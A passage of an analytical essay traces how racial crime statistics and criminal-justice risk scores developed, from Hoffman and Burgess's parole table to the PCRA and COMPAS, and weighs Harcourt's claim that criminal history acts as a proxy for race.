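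The journalist Ida B. Wells had examined the lynching figures four years before Hoffman used them. In *Southern Horrors* (1892), she took the *Chicago Tribune*'s count of 728 Black people lynched over eight years and looked at what the mobs had accused them of. Only about a third were accused of rape, and she argued that some of those were innocent. Hoffman's assumption about "the majority" was therefore wrong according to figures a white newspaper had already published. Lynchings could also rise because mobs became more violent, even if Black men committed rape just as often as before.

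### Why poverty explained only some people's crime

Hoffman compared Black people with immigrants to rule out poverty as an explanation. Muhammad makes the same comparison to ask why so many experts accepted that explanation for immigrants but not for Black people. Both groups came to Northern cities poor and often illiterate, and both had high rates of crime and disease. Reformers built settlement houses in immigrant districts, where educated volunteers lived among the poor and offered classes and other help.

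In 1903 the economist William Ripley described immigrants as an ignorant and lawless "horde". But he blamed their upbringing rather than their nature, and called them "fellow passengers on our ship of state". In 1909 he warned against judging all Italians by one Italian's crime, but according to Harvard Magazine, he did not extend the warning to Black Americans.

The comparison between Black people and white immigrants is imperfect because their recorded arrest and imprisonment rates differed widely. By Hoffman's figures, Chicago police arrested Black residents at about three times the rate they arrested Italians, and arrested Poles at a rate below the city average. Willcox calculated that Black people's imprisonment rate was three times that of foreign-born white people in the Northeast, and more than six times in the Midwest. A reformer could reasonably have thought that such a large difference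 needed further explanation.

But the prison count especially exaggerated this difference between immigrants and Black people, since immigrants had the shortest sentences and Black prisoners the longest. Something other than race could also explain the difference. Willcox reported that unions often refused to admit Black workers and then opposed the hiring of anyone who was not a member. An Italian labourer might face contempt and low wages, but he had a better chance of overcoming them than a Black worker did.

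Many Americans did blame immigrants' crime on their ancestry, so Muhammad's contrast describes the urban reformers he studied better than it describes white Americans in general. Congress sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924, partly under the influence of eugenics, the movement to improve the population by controlling who had children. Eugenics also influenced early risk scoring.

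Not every white expert explained Black crime by biology. M. V. Ball, a prison doctor in Philadelphia, complained that Hoffman had neglected the "sociologic factor". Willcox thought that obeying the law was "not an instinct or birthright, but a product of training", and blamed Black crime on family life weakened by slavery and on competition for work. The publisher's description of Muhammad's book is therefore too sweeping when it says that liberals and conservatives alike accepted high Black crime rates as evidence of racial inferiority. Still, Willcox looked for the cause mainly among Black people, and his main remedy was to give Black children schooling that would make up for what he saw as their families' failings.

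### Policing and the national crime reports

Muhammad argues that the two explanations led to two kinds of policing. In white and immigrant districts, reformers made police work more like social work, while policing in Black neighbourhoods remained harsh and often abusive. The historian Adam Hodges writes that when Black Southerners began moving north in large numbers during the 1910s, they met police intimidation and violence in many places.

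In Chicago, a race riot in 1919 killed 23 Black people and 15 white people. An official commission found that about twice as many Black people as white people had faced charges. That disparity is hard to explain by who did the attacking, because most of the dead were Black. Judges and other officials told the commission that the police arrested Black people more readily, and the commission warned readers not to trust the racial crime figures.

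In 1930 the federal government took over the Uniform Crime Reports, an annual collection of figures sent in by local police. Arrest statistics became more standardised, but according to Muhammad, records in the 1930s no longer distinguished immigrants or ethnic groups among white offenders. He calls this "statistical white flight", after white families' departure from neighbourhoods where Black families were arriving.

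In Hoffman's Chicago table, the Irish, the Italians and everyone else who was not Black together made up 98.7 percent of the population and 90.2 percent of arrests, so their share of arrests was 0.9 times their share of the population. For Black people, the ratio was 7.5. Grouping everyone else together hides the high Irish and Italian ratios and makes Black people look like the only group with a crime problem, though nobody's behaviour has changed.

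Officials may have had an innocent reason to drop the old categories, since immigration had fallen and the immigrants' American-born children were harder to classify. Muhammad's point about the effect does not depend on their motive. In a talk at Boston College, he offered $100,000 to anyone who could say how many Italian Americans had committed armed robbery in the previous quarter.

He has since looked for cases in which white offenders received more sympathy. The Baumes laws of the 1920s imposed life in prison for a fourth felony. Lawmakers meant them for gangsters, but they mostly affected petty criminals, almost all of them white. Judges and prosecutors rebelled, juries refused to convict, and Franklin Roosevelt won the laws' repeal just before he became president in 1933. By contrast, Congress took 24 years to narrow the difference between crack and powder cocaine sentences. This contrast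 is the kind of evidence that would support Michelle Alexander's claim about racial indifference, but one quick repeal and one slow reform are not enough to establish a pattern.

In a 2012 interview, Muhammad traced stop-and-frisk, New York's policy of stopping and searching people on the street, to the Black Codes. He said both gave officers "the widest berth of discretion" to challenge a Black man about where he was going. The comparison is fair with regard to discretion, although Mississippi's code also explicitly named Black people.

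### What the book leaves open

Muhammad dates the statistical debate about Black "dysfunction" to 1890, while scholars had long dated it to the 1960s. In a passage quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, he writes that in 1890 prison statistics "for the first time became the basis of a national discussion" about Black people as a dangerous group. The historian Elizabeth Hinton told Harvard Magazine that nobody could now write about crime in the United States without engaging with that earlier date. Muhammad's claim is only about the national discussion, since alarming figures were available well before 1890. Du Bois found that from 1836 to 1845, Black people were about 7 percent of Philadelphia's population and 48 percent of the people sent to its county prison. The 1870 and 1880 censuses also counted prisoners by race.

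His book is mainly about the North, but about 80 percent of Black prisoners in 1890 were in the South. Southern officials, through vagrancy arrests and convict leasing, therefore produced most of the national figure that worried Northern readers. This strengthens his case that the figure was a poor guide to racial character, but it also means the book better explains how people interpreted the figure than how it came about.

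Most of his evidence also comes from scholars and reformers. It shows what educated people believed and wrote to one another, but a Chicago policeman in 1919 could have treated a Black man as a suspect without having read Hoffman. Prejudice could have shaped both the books and the arrests without either causing the other.

A history of ideas also does not settle how much crime people committed. In a class at Harvard, one of Muhammad's students, a Black police officer, recited the murder rates among Black residents of several cities and asked how police could ignore them. Muhammad later said that he would have pointed to the early 20th century, when violence in immigrant districts led to playgrounds, settlement houses and police reform, while Black districts with much of the same violence got no such investment. That answer does not dispute the murder rates, but it assumes that the investment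 helped reduce crime among immigrants. Higher wages or a smaller share of young men might have reduced it as much.

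## How risk scoring came to rest on the criminal record

Hoffman and Willcox used crime figures to describe a whole race. In the 1930s, Illinois began to use similar figures to decide which prisoners to parole. Harcourt believes that these calculations once drew on many facts about a prisoner's life and gradually came to depend on one, the criminal record.

### Harcourt's answer to the reformers

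Like the reformers he criticised in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt wanted far fewer people in prison. By the time he revised the 2010 essay in 2015, former US attorney general Eric Holder had asked the U.S. Sentencing Commission to look further into risk scores for sentencing and parole.

The reformers' case still has support. The law professor Slobogin (2024) argues that using risk scores could reduce the number of people of every ethnicity in jail and prison, shorten sentences for low-risk offenders and still protect the public from the most dangerous ones. He adds that most states would first have to change their sentencing laws, because fixed terms leave little room for a score to affect the sentence.

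Harcourt concluded that releasing people by risk score would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons, because risk has come to mean little more than criminal history, and criminal history has become a proxy for race. He granted that scores have political advantages, since they protect officials from blame when a released prisoner commits another crime, but he thought the harm to racial justice outweighed them. In the 2010 version, he proposed sending fewer people to prison in the first place, citing evidence that new admissions had done more than long sentences to fill the prisons.

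He also offered a warning from the history of mental hospitals, which Marquette University Law School summarises. In the 1970s, officials increasingly used risk to decide whom to commit, and the non-white share of admissions rose from 18.3 percent in 1968 to 31.7 percent in 1978.

That share could rise without any increase in the number of non-white patients. Suppose a hospital admitted 183 non-white and 817 white patients in the first year. If it still admitted 183 non-white patients ten years later but only 394 white ones, the non-white share would rise by as much as Harcourt reports. The two percentages also don't separate the effect of judging people by risk from the effects of other changes in mental health care during those ten years.

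### Burgess's parole table

In 1917, Illinois judges began giving indeterminate sentences for most crimes, which left parole officials to decide when each prisoner was ready to leave. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes how badly this worked at first. One supervisor and three assistants were responsible for more than 7,000 prisoners, and they spent two or three minutes with a man, if they saw him at all. Researchers who later examined the files wrote that prisoners were "guessed out of" prison. The researchers sometimes needed a day or more to put a single file in order.

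The state enlarged the parole board in 1927, and its chairman asked three professors to study the system. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, thought the board could predict who would succeed on parole. He took the records of 3,000 paroled men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and noted which of them had violated it.

Burgess then sorted the men by 22 factors. Several described the crime, the trial and the sentence. Others covered the prisoner's work record, marriage, parents, neighbourhood, age and conduct in prison. A psychiatrist supplied the prisoner's mental age, personality type and prognosis. Burgess also recorded the nationality of the prisoner's father and the prisoner's "social type", such as hobo or gangster.

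For every category within a factor, Burgess calculated the percentage of men who had violated parole. These are some of his results for social type at two of the prisons:

| Social type | Violated parole, Pontiac | Violated parole, Joliet |
|---|---|---|
| All prisoners | 22.1% | 28.4% |
| Hobo | 14.3% | 70.5% |
| Ne'er-do-well | 32.8% | 63.0% |
| Gangster | 22.7% | 24.1% |
| Recent immigrant | 36.8% | 4.0% |
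| Farm boy | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| Drug addict | 4.3% | 83.3% |

A "ne'er-do-well" was a man who was always in trouble with the law but did not live entirely by crime. The rates for some types differ so much between the two prisons that they were probably based on very few men, or on labels that meant different things at each prison.

Finally, Burgess turned the rates into a score with 21 equally weighted factors. A man received one point for each factor on which his category had a better record than average.

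Peter, an invented prisoner at Joliet, is a recent immigrant with a Polish father and an "egocentric" personality. Men with Polish fathers had one of the lowest violation rates, so Peter gets a point, assuming that Burgess kept the father's nationality among his 21 factors. He gets a second point because recent immigrants at Joliet had a rate of 4.0 percent, far below the average of 28.4 percent. Egocentric men there had a rate of 38.0 percent, so he gets no point for personality. If he does better than average on 14 of the other 18 factors, his total is 16.

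That puts Peter in the best group. Of the men with 16 to 21 points, 1.5 percent had violated parole, compared with 76 percent of those with two to four points. Men with Irish fathers had one of the highest violation rates, so if Peter's father had been Irish, Peter would have scored 15 and missed the best group, even if he had done nothing differently.

Only two of the 22 factors dealt directly with a man's past offending: his previous criminal record, and whether he was a first, occasional, habitual or professional offender. A spotless past therefore counted about as much as favourable ratings for his father and his social type. If later instruments gave the criminal record much more weight, Harcourt is right about the direction of change.

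Burgess tested his score on the same men whose records he had used to build it, so his figures made it look more accurate than it would have been in use. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, avoided this by splitting 1,192 Minnesota parolees into two nearly equal groups and testing the method on men he had not used to build it. He also classified men a second time to see whether he would give them the same labels, including the same social type.

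Illinois put Burgess's system into use in 1932 and 1933, and the legislature paid for "sociologists and actuaries" to calculate each prisoner's chances. As late as 1961, only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions.

### Eugenics and the first scores

Some of the people who developed these scores believed that most crime comes from people with inherited defects. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces risk scoring to this theory. Its believers divided offenders into "normals", who had given in to a moment of weakness, and "sub-normals", whom nobody could reform. An indeterminate sentence let a parole board release a "normal" thief quickly and hold a "sub-normal" one for decades over the same theft. Long imprisonment also kept people from having children. Scores were meant to help the board decide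 which group an offender belonged to.

Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck, a married couple who ran a research group at Harvard, studied men from the Massachusetts Reformatory. They built a score from only seven factors, six about a man's life before he entered the reformatory and one about his time there. The Gluecks believed that some people were born with criminal tendencies, visible in their personality and physique. They wanted special tribunals to identify such people and lock them up for life, without the usual protections of a criminal trial. But they thought the state could still guide a child with these tendencies away from crime.

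Burgess's link to eugenics is harder to establish, because he belonged to the Chicago School of sociology, which was famous for explaining crime by social conditions. Stevenson and Cox concede that a modern reader may not notice any eugenics in most early work on risk scores, and they infer its influence largely from the language, the purpose of the scores and their creators' beliefs. They argue that Chicago sociologists kept the idea of inborn defects and added social causes to it. Burgess's list of factors fits that description, since it included mental age and a psychiatric prognosis as well as neighbourhood and work record.

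But his findings did not suit the eugenicists, many of whom wanted to keep out Italians, Poles and other recent arrivals. The sons of these immigrants had the lowest parole violation rates in Burgess's study, while men of Irish, British and German descent had the highest. Burgess also wrote that a man with an even chance of violating parole did not necessarily have to serve his maximum sentence, and that the board could instead release him and supervise him more closely.

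Stevenson and Cox warn that these origins do not automatically make today's risk scores wrong. A court could use a score to decide who should get help, and a judge without one could still treat defendants as born criminals. They worry that people may take "high risk" to describe someone's character when it describes the person's situation. In their example, a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, and the sensible response is to feed them.

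Eugenics also influenced habitual-offender laws, which use the criminal record directly, without a risk score, to impose much longer sentences on people with earlier convictions. The best-known modern examples are the "three strikes" laws of the 1990s. *New Report Reveals How Eugenics Still Shapes the U.S. Criminal Legal System* (Hanks, 2025) describes a report by the law professor Daniel Loehr for The Sentencing Project, a non-profit that campaigns against mass imprisonment. Loehr found that early supporters saw these laws as an alternative to forced sterilisation, because a man serving a long enough sentence could not pass on his supposed criminal genes. He quotes legislators in California, Vermont and Colorado who defended the laws on these grounds. Nazi Germany adopted a habitual-offender law in 1933, and 49 American states still have one.

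Evidence from three states cannot establish why all the others passed their laws. Many voters also support long sentences for repeat offenders for reasons unrelated to heredity, such as a belief that someone who has ignored several warnings deserves more punishment. And although eugenicists often despised racial minorities, most of the people sentenced under the Baumes laws of the 1920s were white. Loehr's history is therefore better evidence that the criminal record was once used as a proxy for bad heredity than that it was used as a proxy for race.

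### Race as an explicit factor

Some parole scores used race openly. Burgess treated "Negro" as a possible nationality for a prisoner's father. This was the second-largest group, with 569 of his 3,000 men, but he did not report how often its members violated parole.

California's first base expectancy score, which estimated how likely a prisoner was to succeed on parole, used only four factors: race, the type of offence, earlier commitments to prison and the number of escapes. A Black prisoner and a white prisoner with identical records could therefore receive different scores. Marquette University Law School reports Harcourt's finding that parole officials openly used race as a predictor from the 1930s to the 1970s.

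The federal parole score of the 1970s did not include race, and *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie 2020) found that all the commonly used algorithms now leave it out. The main legal reason is the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Courts are deeply suspicious of any official decision that openly treats people differently by race, but under *Washington v. Davis* they allow unequal effects unless a challenger proves a discriminatory purpose. Removing race therefore made the scores much easier to defend in court, whether or not it changed which prisoners benefited from them.

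Harcourt and Gross disagree about how much race explains this history. In *Against Prediction* (2007), Harcourt wrote that the trouble with racial profiling "is about the profiling, not about race". By profiling he meant singling people out because they share a trait with a group that offends more. He argued that profiling on any trait can do harm, partly through the ratchet effect. Targeting a group raises its share of recorded crime, which seems to justify more targeting. For example, if tax inspectors audited plumbers more than other tradesmen, they would catch more plumbers cheating, and plumbers would soon seem unusually dishonest.

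Gross replied in her review that the two histories were inseparable. Burgess wrote about cities and race with Robert Park, a sociologist who helped found the study of race relations in the United States. Gross did not think it a coincidence that researchers developing theories of race also put race into their parole scores. White Americans had linked Blackness with crime since slavery, and she thought this explained why the ratchet effect was so strong for Black people. She also doubted that officials had adopted prediction simply because the statistical tools were available, and suspected that racial ideology played a part.

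Gross explains persuasively why these methods weighed so heavily on Black Americans. Tax inspectors could treat plumbers unfairly, but plumbers would not also face vagrancy arrests, convict leasing and books like Hoffman's. Her evidence about Burgess is weaker, because his work with Park does not show that racial theory influenced the parole table. Harcourt's point matters most for the future because, if he is right, profiling would do harm even in a country without racism, and removing race from a score would not be enough to make it fair.

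Gross and Harcourt reached similar practical conclusions. Gross supported Harcourt's proposal that police choose whom to search at random instead of by profile. Two years after her review, Harcourt made racial imbalance his main objection to risk scores in an essay, which brought his argument closer to hers.

### Fewer factors, and most of them from the record

As more parole boards adopted scores in the 1970s, the lists of factors became shorter. The U.S. Parole Commission used the Salient Factor Score, which had seven factors. Four came from the prisoner's record: earlier convictions, earlier imprisonment, age when first committed to an institution, and whether the authorities had ever revoked his parole. The others were drug history, employment history and whether the current offence involved car theft or cheques. The score's designers borrowed Burgess's method of adding up points because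 staff could do it easily by hand.

The change is clear when the instruments stand side by side:

| Instrument | Factors from the criminal record | Other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Burgess, 1928 | Previous record, type of offender | Twenty others, including work, neighbourhood, father's nationality and social type |
| California base expectancy score | Earlier commitments to prison | Race, type of offence, escapes |
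| Salient Factor Score | Earlier convictions, earlier imprisonment, age at first commitment, parole revocations | Drug history, employment, car theft or cheque offence |
| Federal sentencing guidelines, 1987 | Criminal history category | Seriousness of the offence |
| LSI-R and COMPAS | Past offending | Work, family, friends, drug use and other circumstances |
| Public Safety Assessment | Seven factors, such as past convictions and missed court dates | Age, whether the current charge is violent |

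A risk score can use few factors without relying mainly on the criminal record. The California score had as few factors as any, but only one was about earlier prison terms. The Salient Factor Score is much better evidence for Harcourt's argument, because more than half of its factors came from the criminal record.

His other main example is the federal sentencing guidelines. From 1987, judges found the sentence on a grid, with 43 levels for the seriousness of the crime on one side and categories for criminal history on the other. The U.S. Sentencing Commission consulted the Salient Factor Score when it designed those categories. The commission declared race, sex, religion and social class irrelevant, and ruled that judges should not ordinarily depart from the grid because of factors such as a defendant's education, job or family ties. Most states with guidelines use a similar grid.

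The guidelines are weaker evidence that *risk* came to mean criminal history, because predicting crime was only one of their purposes. The commission calculated the average sentences judges had been giving, then raised or lowered some of them. A judge may punish repeat offenders more because they seem more blameworthy, even if their predicted chance of committing another crime is very low. The guidelines do show how much criminal records came to matter in sentencing.

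The commission also kept the number of factors small so that different judges would apply the guidelines consistently. An early draft by one of its members tried to measure each offender's guilt in detail, with a formula that used the squares and cube roots of property values. The other commissioners found it unworkable. They feared that judges who had to consider too many factors would apply them differently and recreate the unequal sentences that the guidelines were supposed to end. Harcourt stresses the wish to predict crime from as few facts as possible, but in this case consistency seems at least as important.

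Supporters of today's risk scores often cite this history to argue that the scores merely improve on tools courts have long used. In *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment*, Eaglin objects that the older tools also changed what people wanted from punishment. She argues that rehabilitation used to mean helping offenders reform and rejoin society, and now mostly means managing their behaviour through surveillance. If she is right, accuracy is too narrow a test, because a score may predict rearrest well and still lead officials to care less about whether a person's life improves.

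### Scores that count more than the record

Two of the best-known later instruments do not fit Harcourt's first premise well. The LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised) brought back the long list of factors. When Harcourt surveyed parole boards for his 2007 book, eight states were using it, and so were authorities in Canada and the United Kingdom. COMPAS, a commercial instrument, also asks about much more than past offences. It has a section called "Family Criminality", with questions about relatives' arrests and convictions (Laufer 2019, *Compounding Injustice*).

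These instruments grew out of a different idea, that a score should guide treatment. The Congressional Research Service (2015) describes the "need principle", which holds that treatment should address whatever contributes to a person's offending. Nobody can change a past conviction, but a prison can treat an addiction or teach a trade, so staff who plan treatment have to ask about drugs and work. Harcourt thought the LSI-R had so many factors partly because officials used it for several purposes besides parole.

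Starr (2013), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, objected to the extra factors, arguing that a judge violates equal protection by giving someone a longer sentence because of demographic traits or poverty. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, wrote that the justice system still openly discriminated by class. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, examined questions about people's attitudes, friends and families, and considered whether attitudes can be proxies for race.

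Harcourt's premise therefore does not hold for every current instrument. It can still be partly true of the longer ones, because a few questions can account for most of the differences in people's scores. If ten of a questionnaire's 50 questions are about the criminal record, and nearly everyone gives the same answers to the other 40, differences in their scores will come almost entirely from the record. To find out how far this happens with the LSI-R or COMPAS, a researcher would have to compare people's total scores with their answers on each topic.

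Some of the extra questions also bring in other people's criminal records. A woman who has never been arrested can get a higher risk score if the instrument includes a question about her brother's convictions. Her score then depends partly on where police patrolled when he was young and what prosecutors decided to do with his case.

Starr and Harcourt published their objections in the same 2015 issue of the Federal Sentencing Reporter. Starr attacked punishment based on "poverty and identity", and Harcourt attacked scores that depend on the criminal record. Satisfying both is difficult, because removing questions about jobs, schooling and family stops an instrument from penalising poverty directly but gives the record more influence on the result.

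Many designers have removed those questions. Yang and Dobbie found that a number of algorithms leave out employment and education as well as race. One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose designers searched 750,000 cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions for the factors that best predicted how defendants would behave before trial. None of the nine factors they chose is about work, education, family or friends, so Harcourt's premise fits the PSA much better than the LSI-R.

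Mayson doubts that any choice of factors can solve the problem. She argues that every prediction uses the past to guess the future, so if past arrests were racially unequal, predictions of future arrests will be too. In her view, an accurate score would reproduce the inequality even if its designers removed every factor closely linked to race.

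## What it means for a criminal record to be a proxy for race

Harcourt wrote that criminal history "has become a proxy for race", but "proxy" has several meanings. His claim is easy to prove under some of them and almost certainly false under others.

In the loosest sense, a proxy is a correlate, a trait that members of one group have more often than members of another. Owning an ashtray is a correlate of smoking because smokers are more likely to own one.

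A strict proxy predicts an outcome only because it is correlated with something else that predicts the outcome. People who own ashtrays get more lung cancer, but only because they are more likely to smoke. Among smokers, those with ashtrays are no more likely to get cancer than those without. A criminal record would be a strict proxy for race if it predicted rearrest only because people with records are more likely to be Black.

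A mediator is a factor through which one thing affects another. Smoking causes cancer by damaging cells in the lungs, so the damage is a mediator. A criminal record would be a mediator if Black people were more likely to get one, for whatever reason, and people of any race were more likely to be rearrested if they had one.

A proxy can also be a trait that someone deliberately chooses in order to sort people by race without saying so. Mississippi's delegates did this in 1890 when they chose which crimes would disqualify a man from voting. Such a trait need not predict anything. Criminal records predict rearrest well, which gave the designers of modern risk instruments an obvious reason other than race to use them. Harcourt's argument does not require that the designers had a racial motive.

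### An example with two groups

Suppose that 200 people are awaiting trial, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Sixty members of group A have a criminal record, but only 20 members of group B do. The table shows how many people the police would rearrest if the court released everyone:

| | If the record is a strict proxy | If the record is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, with a record (60 people) | 30 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
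| Group A, no record (40 people) | 20 (50%) | 10 (25%) |
| Group B, with a record (20 people) | 5 (25%) | 10 (50%) |
| Group B, no record (80 people) | 20 (25%) | 20 (25%) |

If the record is a strict proxy, people with and without records have the same rearrest rate within each group. When the groups are combined, police rearrest 35 of the 80 people with records, or 44 percent, and 40 of the 120 people without, or 33 percent. The record therefore appears to predict rearrest to anyone who doesn't know which group people belong to, but only because most people with records belong to group A, which has the higher rearrest rate.

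If the record is a mediator, the groups still have different overall rates, 40 percent for A and 30 percent for B. But once a judge knows whether someone has a record, knowing the person's group adds no information about their risk.

If the judge detains everyone with a record, the same 60 members of group A and 20 members of group B go to jail in both cases, so the burden on group A is three times as heavy in each.

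The cases differ in what detention achieves. Suppose the judge released the 20 members of group B who have records and detained any 20 other members of group B instead. The expected number of rearrests would stay the same if the record is a strict proxy, but rise by five if it is a mediator. A judge who relies on a mediator can therefore give a public-safety reason for choosing those people, while a judge who relies on a strict proxy is in effect detaining people for belonging to group A, along with a few members of group B who happen to have records too.

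Harcourt's prediction that risk scores will worsen the racial imbalance in prisons does not depend on this difference. It requires only that criminal records correlate with race and that officials rely on them more than they otherwise would. The difference matters for whether the imbalance can be justified and whether a statistician could remove it.

Calling a criminal record a mediator also does not explain why more members of group A have a record. They may have committed more crimes, or the police may have watched them more closely.

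### What prison admissions can show

Harcourt's evidence is the racial make-up of people entering prison. By Harcourt's figures, Black people were 23.1 percent of those admitted to state prisons in 1926, 51.8 percent in 1991 and 47 percent in 1997. Langan's *Racism on Trial* (1985) described the same rise up to 1982, when nearly one in two people entering state prisons was Black.

Black people made up about 9 percent of the population in 1926 and 13 percent by 2000. Given these shares, they entered state prison at about three times the rate of everyone else in 1926 and nearly six times the rate in 1997. The prison figures count people as they enter, so long sentences do not inflate them as they did the count of prisoners in the 1890 census.

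The figures are good evidence that a prison record is a correlate of race, and that the correlation grew much stronger over the century. They cannot show that the record is a strict proxy or a mediator, because telling those apart requires following people with and without records to see whom the police arrest again.

The prison admission figures also do not show that a record reveals a person's race, since 53 percent of new prisoners in 1997 were not Black. Most people with criminal records have never been to state prison, and risk assessment instruments such as the Public Safety Assessment also count minor convictions and missed court dates. The racial gap in those could be larger or smaller than the gap in prison admissions.

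### Skeem and Lowenkamp's reply

The main reply to Harcourt is *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016), in which Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). Federal probation officers use the PCRA to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction and what help to offer them. It has 15 questions worth up to 18 points. Half of those points come from the criminal history section, which also includes the person's age. The rest come from questions about work and education, family and social support, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change.

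The study's abstract reports a sample of 34,794 federal offenders, but the main analysis covers 33,074, half Black and half white. The researchers matched each Black person with a white person of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence, and followed everyone for at least a year.

They first looked for predictive bias, which means that the same score goes with different actual outcome rates in different groups. They found little. These are the percentages of people in each risk category whom police arrested again:

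| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low to moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The difference between the races is at most four percentage points in any category, and its direction varies. For violent arrests, the score slightly overestimated the risk of white offenders.

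Black offenders had higher scores on average, at 7.37 points compared with 6.23 for white offenders. The gap was about a third of the typical spread of scores within each group (*d* = 0.34), so the two groups' scores mostly overlapped. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the gap, and work and education for 28 percent.

To decide whether criminal history was a proxy or a mediator, Skeem and Lowenkamp used criteria that Kraemer and colleagues published in a psychiatry journal. Under these criteria, criminal history is a proxy for race only if race comes first, the two are correlated, and race alone predicts the outcome as well as any combination of the two. The first two conditions held, though the correlation was weak (0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The third failed because criminal history predicted violent arrest much better than race did, with correlations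 of 0.21 and 0.05.

Criminal history also predicted arrest among people of the same race. In a randomly chosen pair of Black offenders, one later arrested for violence and one not, the arrested person would have the higher criminal history score about 71 percent of the time. For a pair of white offenders, the figure is about 75 percent. A strict proxy for race would do no better than chance in either comparison.

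The researchers therefore concluded that criminal history was a mediator, and calculated that it accounted for 76 percent of the relationship between race and later violent arrest. They warned that associations like these cannot prove causation.

This is strong evidence against calling the record a strict proxy, at least among federal offenders, but much weaker evidence against Harcourt's conclusion, because a mediator can burden one group as heavily as a proxy can. Skeem and Lowenkamp largely accept this, and here they agree with Harcourt more than their verdict suggests. They write that relying heavily on criminal history in sentencing will add more to racial disparities in imprisonment than relying on other good predictors less closely tied to race. They also warn policymakers against responding to controversy over the other factors by narrowing an instrument to criminal history.

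The gap in scores would also be larger in practice, because probation officers score everyone they see, not just pairs of people matched by age, sex and offence. Among all 48,475 people eligible for the study, Black offenders were younger and more often male than white offenders, and *d* was 0.56, compared with 0.34 in the matched sample. Matching makes sense for separating the effect of race from that of age, but the unmatched figure better indicates how unequally decisions based on the score would affect the two groups.

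The sample also leaves out the largest difference in criminal history, between having a record and having none. Everyone in it had a federal conviction, so the study compared people with longer and shorter records. A judge setting bail sees many people with no record, and the racial gap in who has a record could be much wider than the gap in how long the records are.

How closely a criminal record follows race also depends on what an instrument counts. Skeem and Lowenkamp report racial gaps in criminal history scores of 0.19 to 0.29 in four places with sentencing guidelines. An earlier analysis of 21 studies, using a different scale of past offending, found a gap of only 0.06. On the PCRA, the number of earlier arrests accounted for 43 percent of the racial gap in criminal history, more than any other item. An instrument that counted only serious convictions might therefore have a smaller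 gap, although it might also predict less well.

Marquette University Law School's *Race and Risk Assessment* (2017) finds the study's results reassuring, with several cautions. Federal courts handle an unusual mix of cases, with many drug, gun and immigration offences, so a state instrument might perform differently. The study also measured rearrest rather than offending, and the police may arrest "usual suspects" more readily. Even without bias, a high-risk rating was a poor guide to what a particular person would do. Police arrested only 21 percent of high-risk offenders for a violent crime, so a judge who added prison time to prevent violence would be wrong about most of them.

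### Taking race out of the weights

A record can be partly a mediator and partly a strict proxy. In a third version of the invented example, people with records have a rearrest rate 25 points higher than people without, and members of group A have a rate 10 points higher than members of group B with the same record:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| With a record | 60% | 50% |
| No record | 35% | 25% |

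A designer who leaves race out of the data will estimate a risk of 57.5 percent for people with records and 28.3 percent for people without. By these estimates, a record adds about 29 percentage points of risk, when it really adds 25. The other four points are part of the difference between the racial groups, counted as an effect of the record because most people with records belong to group A.

Yang and Dobbie call this a proxy effect. A score has a direct effect when it uses race openly, as California's first parole score did. Removing race from a score eliminates the direct effect but can leave a proxy effect. They argue that removing every factor correlated with race, to eliminate the proxy effect too, would not work in practice because nearly all the available factors are correlated with race.

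They propose two other methods. In the "colorblinding-inputs" method, the designer includes race in the data when working out each factor's weight, so that the weight given to a criminal record doesn't also include the effect of race. The designer then calculates everyone's score as if they all had the same, average value for race. In the example, everyone with a record gets 55 percent and everyone without one gets 30 percent, whichever group they belong to, so the difference is back to 25 points.

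The "minorities-as-whites" method calculates the weights using only white defendants, then applies them to everyone. If group B is white, everyone with a record gets a predicted risk of 50 percent and everyone without one gets 25 percent. Race cannot affect the weights because all the defendants used to set them are of the same race.

Both methods would completely remove the effect of a strict proxy. In the first version of the example, where a record makes no difference within either group, everyone would get the same score. But neither method would change anything if the record were purely a mediator. A record would still add 25 points, so 60 members of group A and 20 of group B would still have the higher score.

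Yang and Dobbie tested their two methods on data from New York City's pretrial system. They found substantial proxy effects in nearly all the commonly used algorithms. Both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants a court would detain if it followed the score.

This result qualifies Skeem and Lowenkamp's verdict. Correcting the weights would have made no difference in New York if the record and the other factors had been pure mediators. The federal data contain a hint of the same thing. Among the unmatched offenders, white people had about 19 percent lower odds of any arrest than Black people with the same PCRA score. Race therefore carried some information about arrest that the score did not, and a formula that leaves race out can shift some of that information onto the factors it keeps.

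The two methods face a legal obstacle because the designer must use race to build the score, which most lawyers assume equal protection forbids. Yang and Dobbie reply that their scores never treat two people differently because of race, whereas the usual scores disadvantage Black defendants without explicitly using race. Their argument is persuasive as a matter of fairness, since two people with the same record and other traits would get the same score regardless of race. But a court that objects to any official use of race could still reject it.

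### The dispute over COMPAS

Most public debate about race and risk scores has concerned COMPAS, a commercial instrument. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that it predicted reoffending accurately regardless of race (Humerick, 2020, *Reprogramming Fairness*).

ProPublica found that, among defendants who went two years without a new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of COMPAS found that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates.

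The invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the record is a mediator and a score rates everyone with a record as high-risk. Police rearrest half of the high-risk people in each group, so a high-risk rating means the same thing for both groups. But among the people police do not rearrest, the score rates 30 of 60 in group A as high-risk (50 percent) and only 10 of 70 in group B (14 percent).

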